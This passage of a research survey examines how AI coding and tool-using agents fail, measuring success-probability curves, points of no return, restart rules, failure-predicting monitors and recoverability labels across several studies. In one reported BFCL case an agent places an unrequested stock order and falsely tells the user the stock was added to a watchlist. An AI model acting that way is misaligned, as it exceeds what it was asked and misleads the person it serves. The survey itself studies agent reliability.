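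Dokme and colleagues run similar checks before each attempt in their study of saved errors. Their simulated user generates new replies to the resumed agent because the recorded ones might no longer fit the conversation. They also warn that replaying a finished attempt can give a different result if a command depends on the network.

The success rate of the continuations estimates the prefix value, which Shen and colleagues write as $V(h_t)$ for the history $h_t$ after $t$ steps. At the start it equals $p$, the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run, after step $T$, it is 0. The drop at step $t$ is

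$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

When we add up the drops, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = V(h_0) - V(h_T) = p.$$

Suppose an agent solves a task six times in ten, and in one failed run its prefix value goes from 0.6 to 0.7, then to 0.2, then to 0. The drops are −0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. The second step accounts for five sixths of the loss, and the negative drop is a partial recovery. The drops are relative to the agent's own average, so a mistake it always makes causes no drop.

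### Which failures the curves describe

The drops add up to $p$, so their total is close to zero when the agent nearly always fails the task. Shen and colleagues therefore looked for tasks that the agent solved only some of the time. Their main agent, which used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of these runs. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs, 28 in none, and only 21 in two to six.

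Those 21 tasks account for 84 of the agent's 380 failures. After selection and replay, 47 failed runs from 18 tasks remained. The curves therefore describe failures on tasks within the agent's ability, but most of its failures were on tasks it solved at most once in eight attempts.

The measurement concentrates continuations where they are most informative:

1. Run eight continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from the last step but one.
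2. Where the success rate falls by 0.25 or more between neighbouring points, test the midpoint, and keep halving the gap until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
3. Raise the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
4. Look for a point of no return, using 24 continuations at each candidate step.

Shen and colleagues ran further continuations around steps that other models had marked as mistakes. The total for the main agent was 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per failed run.

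### Sudden and gradual loss

In one run on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent decided the fault was in a different part of the code and searched for the relevant file. The search was harmless, but all 32 continuations from that point failed. By then the transcript contained the wrong diagnosis, and the agent kept following it.

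Shen and colleagues call this kind of failure a cliff. A run is a cliff if its largest drop makes up at least half of its total loss, and erosion otherwise. In one case of erosion, on the algebra library SymPy, six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded. The agent then pursued a wrong idea for over twenty steps while its chance of success gradually fell, and by step 28 none of the continuations succeeded.

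Of the 47 runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. These counts come from smoothed curves that can only fall. This keeps noise from looking like a series of losses and recoveries, but it also hides some real recoveries. In a run on the web framework Django, for example, two of eight continuations succeeded from step 60 and all eight succeeded from step 70, yet the original run failed.

The largest drop in success probability usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. The agent was only reading at 81% of the steps where the largest drop occurred, but it was also only reading at 75% of all steps, so reading is not especially dangerous. The timing of the drops suggests that a monitor that checks only edits will often be too late.

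The exact position of the largest drop is much less certain. Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure 20 times on each fitted curve, and it found the exact step in only 28% of the simulations and came within three steps in 47%. It found the exact step in 39% of simulations for cliffs and 22% for erosion, where several drops may be about the same size and noise determines which looks largest. One of these curves is therefore usually not enough evidence to claim that a run failed because of step 23 in particular.

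### A point of no return at 0.15

Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the earliest step from which the 95% upper bound on the prefix value stays at or below 0.15. With 24 continuations, the bound is 0.10 if none succeed and 0.19 if one does, so a single success puts the bound above the threshold. Their approximate formula is slightly less strict than the exact one, which gives 0.12 when all 24 fail.

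In another Django run, 1 of 32 continuations succeeded from the step identified as the point of no return. This gives an upper bound of about 0.13 on the probability of success, which is low enough for the step to count as a point of no return even though success is still possible from there.

True dead ends were probably rare in these runs. The agent could undo its edits, and the best possible policy could write the correct fix in a few commands, so $P^*$ presumably stayed close to 1 until the last few steps. A rule that stopped runs only at true dead ends would hardly ever stop one early enough to save anything.

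All 47 runs had a point of no return by this test, a median of 6 steps after the largest drop. The median delay was 2 steps for cliffs and 13 for erosion. Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more reliable than the decisive step because a statistical test supports it. However, the definition also requires the chance of success to stay low afterwards, while the test covers one step at a time and the search does not repeat it at every later step.

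The reported point of no return is wrong in one run on the documentation tool Sphinx. It is step 76, but four of eight continuations succeeded from step 94 and all eight from step 96. In three other runs, the point of no return also comes before the largest drop in success probability. In two of these it is step 0, before the agent has done anything. The agent had solved each of these two tasks in two of eight original attempts, so the label there means that the task is hard for this agent and doesn't identify a mistake.

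### When is a fresh start worth more?

An agent with a poor chance of success can discard its work and use its remaining steps on a new attempt. Let $R(b)$ be the chance that a fresh run succeeds within $b$ steps, which Shen and colleagues estimate from the eight original runs of each task. Their graded rule restarts at the first step where

$$R(100-t) - V(h_t) \ge 0.10.$$

The cut-off rule restarts at the point of no return, whatever a fresh start is worth. This is the study's direct comparison between a graded value and a verdict of near-deadness:

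| When the agent restarts | Failed runs restarted | Average step | Expected success, failed runs | Expected success, all runs of these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 of 47 | – | 0 | 0.44 |
| when a fresh start is worth 0.10 more | 30 of 47 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| at the largest drop | 47 of 47 | 29 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| at the point of no return | 47 of 47 | 43 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| always at step 10 | 47 of 47 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

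The cut-off rule does worse than the graded one mainly because it restarts too late. In about half of the 47 runs, the point of no return came so late that none of the task's original runs had succeeded in as few steps as remained. In one SymPy run, the graded rule restarts at step 2, where the agent has a 0.57 chance of success if it continues and a 0.75 chance if it starts again. That run's point of no return is step 90, which leaves ten steps for a task that takes far longer.

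The example also shows why no fixed cut-off can replace the graded rule. A run with a 0.57 chance of success is far from hopeless, but restarting is still better when a fresh start has a 0.75 chance. A run with only a 0.10 chance is worth continuing when a fresh start would have too few steps to succeed. The graded rule never restarts 17 of the runs, and restarting those at the point of no return gained nothing.

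The advantage of 0.04 is small for a sample of 47 runs from 18 tasks, especially since each estimate of $R$ can only be a multiple of 1/8. The cut-off rule is also easier to apply, because it does not require knowing what a fresh start is worth.

The gains over never restarting are less certain than the difference between the two rules, because Shen and colleagues have curves only for failed runs. They therefore assume that the rules based on those curves never restart a run that would have succeeded. The table's last row shows how much this assumption matters. Restarting at step 10 saves more of the failed runs than any other rule in the table, and it comes last only because it also discards runs that would have succeeded. In practice, a controller has to decide whether to restart before the run's outcome is known. The graded rule would still gain on average if its values were exact, since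 $V$ already counts the runs that would have recovered, but with noisy values it would sometimes restart unnecessarily.

### Real restarts

Shen and colleagues tested the graded rule by rerunning the agent eight times for each of the 30 runs that the rule restarts. Of the 240 fresh runs, 39% succeeded. The predicted success rate was 45%, and the value of continuing was 26%.

In 13 of the 30 cases, however, the restart comes at step 0, where starting again and continuing are the same thing. The rule restarts there only because the original eight runs did better than the continuations from the same starting point, which must be chance. Splitting the published results makes the difference clear:

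| Where the rule restarts | Cases | Predicted success of a fresh run | Observed success | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at step 0 | 13 | 45% | 26% | 27% |
| after step 0 | 17 | 45% | 49% | 25% |

At step 0, restarting made no difference, as expected. In the other 17 cases, it nearly doubled the chance of success. This is the study's best evidence that a measured drop in value can guide a useful decision, and it does not depend on the assumption about successful runs. The step-0 cases account for over two fifths of the success that the graded rule adds to failed runs in the earlier table, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.57 is probably an overestimate.

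### First mistakes and falling chances

Developers often ask a language model to read a failed run and mark its first mistake. Shen and colleagues tested whether such labels could replace the success-probability curves, using four OpenAI models as judges. The judges gave 162 labels on the 47 failed runs. Only 7 labels fell at the largest drop in success probability, and 43 came after the point of no return.

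The judges picked 95 different steps in all, and the measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. With 16 continuations on each side, a real fall from 0.4 to 0.3 would go undetected about a third of the time, so some of the 64 may have slightly lowered the agent's chance of success. But only four of the 95 steps showed a drop of 0.2 or more.

Restarting at the judges' labels would have lowered expected success from 0.44 to between 0.36 and 0.41. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest judges, the drop came from restarting successful runs rather than from bad timing. Restarts at its labels would have saved 32% of the failed runs, more than the graded rule's 29%. But it also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, and restarting those would have lost more successes than restarting the failed runs gained.

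Claude Opus 5.5 and a human engineer, who worked from plain pages of each transcript, were much more careful with successful runs. The model marked a mistake in none of the ten, and the engineer marked a mistake in one. Their labels on failed runs were little better at finding drops in the chance of success, which did not fall at 9 of the model's 12 tested labels or at 5 of the engineer's 10.

The labelled steps may still have been errors. The judges had to find the first error that contributed to the failure, and an agent can make an error without lowering its chance of success if it usually makes that error or can still fix it. Conversely, in a run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, none of the four judges found a mistake, but the agent's chance of success fell from about 0.65 to almost 0 at step 19. Seven of eight fresh runs then succeeded.

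### Cost, replay and the shrinking budget

Analysing one failed run takes 331 continuations, which is too many for controlling agents as they work. About 55 of these only tested the judges' labels. Omitting those tests and the extra continuations at the largest drop in success probability reduces the total to 147, but the procedure then finds the exact step in 16% of simulations instead of 28%. Testing fewer points along the run is a better way to reduce the total, since it needs 230 continuations and is about as accurate as the full procedure. Starting the search at a judge's label hardly helped.

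Replay also excludes some runs. It reproduced 70 of 94 exactly, and most of the others diverged because a command printed something different the second time, such as a random token. Runs that use many such commands are therefore under-represented.

The step limit affects what the curves mean. A continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left. Overall, 31% of continuations ran out of steps, rising to 62% for runs that had originally hit the limit. When Shen and colleagues gave the continuations of ten runs a full 100 steps, the largest drop came later in four of them, twice at the very end. A late drop may therefore mean that the agent had too little time left, even if it was still working sensibly. Such a drop can help someone decide whether to stop the run, but it does not reliably show where the agent's reasoning went wrong.

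The curves differed for the second agent, which used the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B. It succeeded in 34% of its runs, and of 60 failed runs, 20 had cliffs and 40 had erosion. The largest drop again came early, at a median of 27% of the run, but the point of no return followed 19 steps later, compared with 6 for the first agent. The graded rule raised expected success only from 0.45 to 0.50, and restarting at the point of no return raised it to 0.47. Restarting at the largest drop raised it the most, to 0.54. More than half of this agent's continuations ran out of steps, so Shen and colleagues advise caution about its restart results. Both agents used the same software and models from the same family, so other agents may fail differently.

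### Predicting success during a run

A small model trained on finished runs can estimate the chance of success in a single pass, without running any continuations. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* uses a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. The monitor was trained on the final outcomes of earlier runs and on how many of the initially failing tests passed after each edit.

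The monitor was tested on tasks that it had not seen, with the same Qwen3.6-27B model that Shen and colleagues used. Its accuracy depends on how many successful runs a user is willing to stop by mistake:

| Successful runs stopped by mistake (target) | Failing runs caught | Failing runs caught using only the step count |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 19.8% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 50.9% |

The step count alone identifies failing runs fairly well because they tend to be longer. The monitor also worked on other agents without retraining, though less well on Gemini 3 Flash, where it caught 22.7% and 44.8% of failing runs.

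At the looser setting, the monitor stops about 39 of every 100 runs, of which about 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch succeeds on about a fifth of the 23 but fails on over a quarter of the 16, so the overall success rate rises only from 66.6% to 66.8%. If the agent can also see the old run's edits and choose whether to apply them, the new attempt succeeds on more of the 23 and fails on far fewer of the 16, and the overall rate reaches 71.8%. This takes 44% more tokens than running each task once.

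This result suggests that a low prefix value can come from the transcript as much as from the files. The restarted agent has the same edits but not the reasoning that produced them, and it does better than an agent that starts with neither. An agent can therefore have almost no chance of success if it continues a run, even though the work from that run would still help another attempt by the same model.

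Liang and colleagues report much weaker predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, their monitor was far from reliable, with an AUC of 0.64 after five steps of runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. At the threshold they chose, it kept 99% of successful runs but caught only 5% of failing ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, it stopped no runs. The thresholds differ from those in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, so the catch rates are not directly comparable.

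A monitor can also predict failure by detecting that a task is hard. That gives little help to someone deciding whether to restart, because a fresh attempt at a hard task will probably fail too. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing runs of the same task. Its model, Precog-RM, turns each run's actions and observations into a point in an abstract space and estimates the chance of success from how close that point is to the average successful run and the average failed run.

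For complete runs on tasks it had not seen in training, Precog-RM reached an AUC of up to 0.95, using about 33 labelled runs of each task. Predicting the outcome of a run in progress is harder. Gill and colleagues let the model stop a run when it was at least 90% confident of either success or failure:

| Benchmark | Runs stopped early | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 45% | 84% |
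| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 37% | 90% |

The predictions were close to chance on AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical cases. The model did no better than an untrained version on benchmarks that were missing from its training data. It also needs some finished runs of the same task, so it is better suited to training, where an agent attempts each task many times, than to a job that an agent does once.

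The model was overconfident on Tau2-Bench, since only 84% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct. This matters for the graded rule, which needs accurate probabilities and not just a good ranking of runs. Shen and colleagues used the same model and benchmark as *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, so their curves could show whether a run that that paper's monitor scores at 0.3 succeeds in about three of ten continuations.

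## What do yes-or-no labels show about agents' errors?

Shen and colleagues needed about 331 continuations to measure the chance of success along one failed run. Most researchers who study agents' mistakes instead give each error a yes-or-no label, which takes less work. Depending on the study, "recoverable" can mean that a fix exists, that the agent fixed the error in the one recorded run, or that it made some progress soon afterwards.

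### Fixable, impossible or unknown

In *SecondChance*, Dokme and colleagues set out to separate errors that an agent failed to fix from errors that nobody could have fixed. They used natural errors, which agents make on their own while attempting a task. Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks in three environments: Tau2-Bench (customer service with a simulated user), BFCL (calls to software functions) and AppWorld (simulated personal apps). A program compared the changes in each run with a reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible errors in both successful and failed runs. A fixed procedure then picked 129 of them without regard to how well any model later recovered.

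Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues gave each error one of three labels:

| Label | Evidence | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| fix demonstrated | a sequence of permitted actions, carried out from the saved point, corrected the error | 57 |
| proven impossible | the environment's code shows that no available operation can produce the corrected state | 15 |
| unknown | neither of these | 57 |

If the goal is the corrected state, a demonstrated fix means that $P^*$ is above 0, and a proof of impossibility means that it is 0. The third label is necessary because a search can miss a fix that exists.

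We can't use these counts to estimate what share of agents' errors are fixable. The unknown group includes all 16 Tau2-Bench errors in which the agent set a wrong value and all 26 AppWorld errors with several effects. Most of the demonstrated fixes are for errors involving a single field or effect, which are easier to fix.

One of the proofs concerns a BFCL run in which the user asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but cannot delete one, and its order counter only goes up. The correction target requires the order book and the counter to be as they were before the order, so no sequence of calls can reach it.

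The proof depends on that target. Many customers would be satisfied with a cancelled order, and if the target were "no active order", a single call would fix the error. "Proven impossible" therefore means that these operations cannot make this particular correction.

### Testing agents on errors with known labels

The models resumed from each saved point with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, with the location of the mistake, or with a repair plan. In 720 runs, the error was one that Dokme and colleagues had proved impossible to fix, and no run corrected it. Without the proofs, these runs would show only that these models' average chance of correction was at most about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. The proofs show that the chance is 0 for any model. The runs are still a useful check on the proofs, since a single correction would have refuted one.

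Of the 12 correctable errors that no model corrected, nine were in AppWorld and three in BFCL. Further studies bring the total for each of the three BFCL errors to at least 196 attempts, a quarter of them with a repair plan. A sequence of permitted actions corrects each of these three errors, but an observer judging by the attempts alone would put the average chance of correction below 2% and might reasonably call them unrecoverable. The runs also corrected four of the 57 errors whose fixability was unknown, which shows that those four were fixable.

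The labels also affect how to interpret a recovery rate. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was tested only on the 75 errors from Tau2-Bench and BFCL, of which 37 had a demonstrated fix. Without help, it recovered from 16% of the 75 errors, and 38 of its 63 failures were on errors with no known fix. With a repair plan, it recovered from 27% of all 75 errors and 54% of the 37 with a demonstrated fix.

### Correcting the error and finishing the task

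Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete only if the agent corrects the error, leaves protected data intact and finishes the task. Where there is a simulated user, the agent must also tell the user about the error, follow the company's policy and make no false claims. Many corrections fell short of this, even with a repair plan:

| Environment | Runs with a repair plan | Error corrected | Recovery complete |
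|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 455 | 54 | 17 |
| BFCL | 444 | 72 | 37 |
| AppWorld | 538 | 25 | 18 |

With a plan, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors in Tau2-Bench, but it completed no recoveries because the user's original request remained unmet in all ten.

An agent can also finish the task without correcting the error. Across all four levels of help, 84 AppWorld runs passed the task's own test, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Someone who resumed runs from these points and counted passed tests would have recorded all 40 as successes.

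The two outcomes therefore need separate values of $P^*$, one where the goal is the corrected state and one where it is the finished task. A state can be a dead end for one goal and not for the other. The AppWorld runs show that an agent can sometimes finish a task while the damage remains, so proving that nobody can undo an error doesn't prove that the task can't be finished.

Corrections don't always last. The agent corrected the error at some point in 84 BFCL runs with a plan, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. In a separate test, a program made the correction before the agent resumed, and the agent still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A label that records whether the agent ever corrected the error will therefore give a higher correction rate than one that checks only at the end of the run.

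### When a fix becomes impossible

For 30 of the BFCL runs, Dokme and colleagues looked for the action after which a fix was no longer possible. They call that action an exact closing point only if they could carry out a fix from the state just before it and prove that none existed just after it. They found nine exact closing points, all at the erroneous action. In another 14 runs, a fix was still possible at the end, and in the remaining seven the answer is unknown.

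The result for the nine runs with a closing point partly follows from the definition. There was nothing to fix before the error, so if a fix is impossible immediately afterwards, the closing point has to be the error. Only preventing the error would have helped in those runs. The other 14 runs are more informative. A run can't leave a dead end, so if a fix exists at the end of a run, one existed at every earlier step too. Those agents could have noticed their mistakes very late and still corrected them.

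### Judging from one failed run

Proofs like these require access to an environment's code. More often, researchers read the record of a run and label it in hindsight. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They marked three steps in each run:

- the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure
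- lock-in, after which the agent made no correct recovery
- the first visible sign that something was wrong, if there was one.

Half of the runs had reached their decisive error by step 7 and lock-in by about step 12. The median visible sign came around step 16, and the median run lasted 27 steps. The median gap between a run's decisive error and its lock-in was only one step. There was no gap in 39% of runs, and the gap was longer than ten steps in 239 runs.

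Zhao and colleagues state that "unrecoverable" means only that they saw no recovery. Every failed run must contain a point with this label, because by definition the agent never recovered for good. A single failure from that point is still compatible with a chance of success as high as 0.95.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows that lock-in can be very different from a dead end. An agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and it built the site in the wrong folder. They place lock-in at step 6, but the agent could presumably have moved the files with a command or two at any point before it ran out of steps. The agent did not know anything was wrong until step 23, when a command failed because the folder was not a repository.

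In parts of the paper, Zhao and colleagues go beyond the careful definition and describe recovery after lock-in as impossible. They found that 82% of the agents kept working after lock-in, and they suggest that detecting this point could save much of the computation that followed it. Stopping these runs at lock-in would have lost no successes, because all of them failed, but a controller that stopped every similar-looking run might also stop some that would have succeeded.

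The annotators agreed closely on the three steps, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This shows that they applied the definitions consistently, but not that the agents were unable to recover. The agreement may be higher because both annotators reviewed the same draft labels from a language model.

Lock-in is much harder to identify without hindsight. Zhao and colleagues gave another language model only the first part of each run and asked whether the agent had already passed lock-in. Even when given the task's requirements, the model identified only 28.8% of the cases in which the agent had passed lock-in, though 82% of its warnings were correct. It rarely warned before lock-in.

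Whether an agent recovered also depends on where we start counting. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, the annotators' labels for a failed run include the first step where the failure becomes visible. In Zhao and colleagues' data, this step comes about ten steps after the decisive error. A fix between the two would count as a recovery if we start from the decisive error, but not if we start from the first visible sign, because there would be nothing yet to recover from.

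*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) treats the first incorrect step as the mistake, whether or not the run later fails. A run can therefore contain a mistake and still succeed, which makes it possible to count recoveries. Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful runs, and in 71% of them the agent had recovered from at least one error.

Some yes-or-no labels don't test whether the agent could have completed its task. *AgentHER* (2026), a method for reusing failed runs as training data, has a rule-based mode that marks a run as recoverable if at least one observation exceeds a minimum length and the failure was not a tool error. This rule may still help to pick out usable records.

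### Errors that agents fix on their own

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted how often agents fix their errors without outside help. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 existing runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models drafted the labels, and three researchers checked every one. An error counts as recovered once the record shows that the local problem is gone, for example when an agent that typed a city into the address bar returns to the airline's page and resumes the search.

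By this standard, agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Half of the desktop recoveries took no more than two steps, though the longest took 78. On the web, half took no more than three steps, and the longest took 48. Recovery rates differed considerably between models. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

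The difference between desktop and web is hard to interpret. The web runs came from a different model and agent program, and their records lacked screenshots, so some recoveries may have left no evidence. In both settings, an error near the end of a run left the agent little time to fix it, but it gets the same label as an error the agent could never have fixed.

As in *SecondChance*, fixing errors and finishing the task often came apart:

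| Errors in the run | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| agent recovered from all of them | 60.0% |
| agent recovered from some | 18.0% |
| agent recovered from none | 20.6% |

The agent still failed in two fifths of the runs where it fixed every error, and it succeeded in a fifth of the runs where it fixed none. Runs where it fixed only some errors did no better than runs where it fixed none. But a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so those tasks may have been harder.

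Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents learn from the first recovery. The difference could also arise because some types of error are easy to fix. An agent that often clicks the wrong field and corrects itself would recover from many errors of the same type without learning anything. Because each repeat counts as a new error, repeating and correcting this small mistake would also raise the overall recovery rate.

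These labels are meant to help a controller decide whether to wait or step in. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor, ReCoF, that takes as input up to five steps ending at the error. Of the errors the agent did not recover from, ReCoF identified 59% to 75%, depending on the agent's model, while a language model asked directly identified 44% to 57%. Duan and colleagues did not test whether stepping in would have helped.

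### Ten decisions to get back on track

In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) set a time limit on recovery. They tested six models on 150 tasks based on the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where the agent sees screenshots and presses keys. In 565 of the 900 runs, they identified a first error and its type. The agent counted as recovered if, within its next ten decisions, it completed the task or made renewed progress over two consecutive steps. By default, each decision covers at most one second of game time, so the agent has at most ten seconds to recover.

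Agents recovered in 179 of the 565 cases, or 31.7%. The rate was 65.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 49.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and between 21.6% and 25.6% for the other four models. Agents recovered least often from errors of perception, such as confusing two markers on the map (19.6%). They recovered most often from errors in the direction or size of a movement (36.3%), perhaps because the next screenshot shows that the car has left the road.

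Chen and colleagues count a case as not recovered if the recording ends too early or the images are inconclusive, so the 31.7% recovery rate is a minimum. The 386 negative cases can include an aircraft that has crashed, which is a dead end, but also an agent that would have got back on track at its twelfth decision and a recording that doesn't show whether the agent recovered. *SecondChance* gives unresolved cases their own label, so they don't add to the count of unfixable errors.

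The criterion is also lenient because it counts an agent as recovered once it steers back onto the road and drives correctly for two steps, even if it then crashes and fails the task.

### Returning to an earlier state

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, used a much stricter test, in which the agent has to put a computer back into the state it was in before an error. Comparing screenshots is not enough, because a hidden settings file may have changed while the screen looks the same. They therefore also require that the same later actions have the same effects as they would in the target state:

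1. Take a successful run and replay its actions three times. Keep it only if all three replays succeed.
2. Return to a point in the run and have a model take one or more wrong actions.
3. Give the agent one, three or ten steps to restore the earlier state.
4. Replay the rest of the original actions. The agent has recovered if the task now succeeds and the restored screen almost exactly matches the original.

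EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average when it wasn't instructed to go back. Explicit instructions raised the rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the tests. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have some ability to recover but rarely use it on their own.

The rate without instructions is a poor measure of whether an agent can still complete its task. An agent that opens the wrong menu can often carry on without first restoring the screen, but this test would count that as a failure. The test can also miss damage. If a wrong action deletes a file that neither the replayed actions nor the task's checker uses, the replay will still succeed.

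Going back seemed to help some agents and hurt others. When Bang and colleagues added explicit recovery to full tasks, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and that of EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the changes are about as large as the variation between those runs, so the drop for EvoCUA-32B is only weak evidence that a failed attempt to go back can leave an agent worse off than carrying on.

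### Why these rates cannot be compared

The four recovery rates answer different questions about different errors:

| Study | Errors | What counts as recovery | Time allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dokme and colleagues | selected errors with lasting effects, mostly made by another model | error corrected and task finished, with nothing else damaged | rest of the run | 16% (best model, no help) |
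| Duan and colleagues | all errors found in the agent's own run | local problem gone | rest of the run | 54.8% (desktop), 32.8% (web) |
| Chen and colleagues | first error in each run | task finished or progress resumed | ten decisions | 31.7% |
| Bang and colleagues | errors caused on purpose | earlier state restored | one, three or ten steps | below 1% (strongest open model, no instructions) |

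Two of these studies tested GPT-6.1 Sol. It recovered from 49.3% of its first errors in the game, but without help it corrected only 21% of the errors in *SecondChance*, even though a correction there counts whether or not the model finishes the task. The model also used more reasoning in the game, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

An agent's recovery rate can change with the definition of recovery, even when the agent and its errors stay the same. Suppose an agent makes one error in each of 100 runs. It fixes 50 of them within ten steps and 10 more later. In 30 runs the error remains, and in the last 10 it is unclear whether the agent fixed it. The agent finishes the task in 20 of the 60 runs in which it fixed the error. Its recovery rate is 60% if we count every fix, 50% if we count only fixes within ten steps, and 67% if we count every fix but leave out the unclear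 runs. If the agent must also finish the task, the rate is 20% of all runs.

### What a proof can show

In Tau2-Bench, 11 of the 12 models tested by Dokme and colleagues corrected no errors in a combined 1,251 runs without a repair plan. That would put the 95% upper bound on their average chance of correcting an error at about 0.24%. Under the same conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 34 errors in 114 runs, or 30%. Someone who had tested only the other 11 models could have wrongly concluded that no model could correct these errors, although that would have been true of the models they tested.

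No new model can fix the 15 errors that Dokme and colleagues proved impossible to fix, as long as the correction target and the environment stay the same. If either changes, as when Railway made its deletions reversible, someone has to check the proof again.

A proof can also help a developer decide what to change. After the agent placed the unwanted stock order, better reasoning could not have restored the order book. The developer would have to prevent such orders, for example by requiring confirmation, or add an operation that removes them. A low recovery rate alone is not enough to decide this, because it could also come from errors that a better agent would fix.
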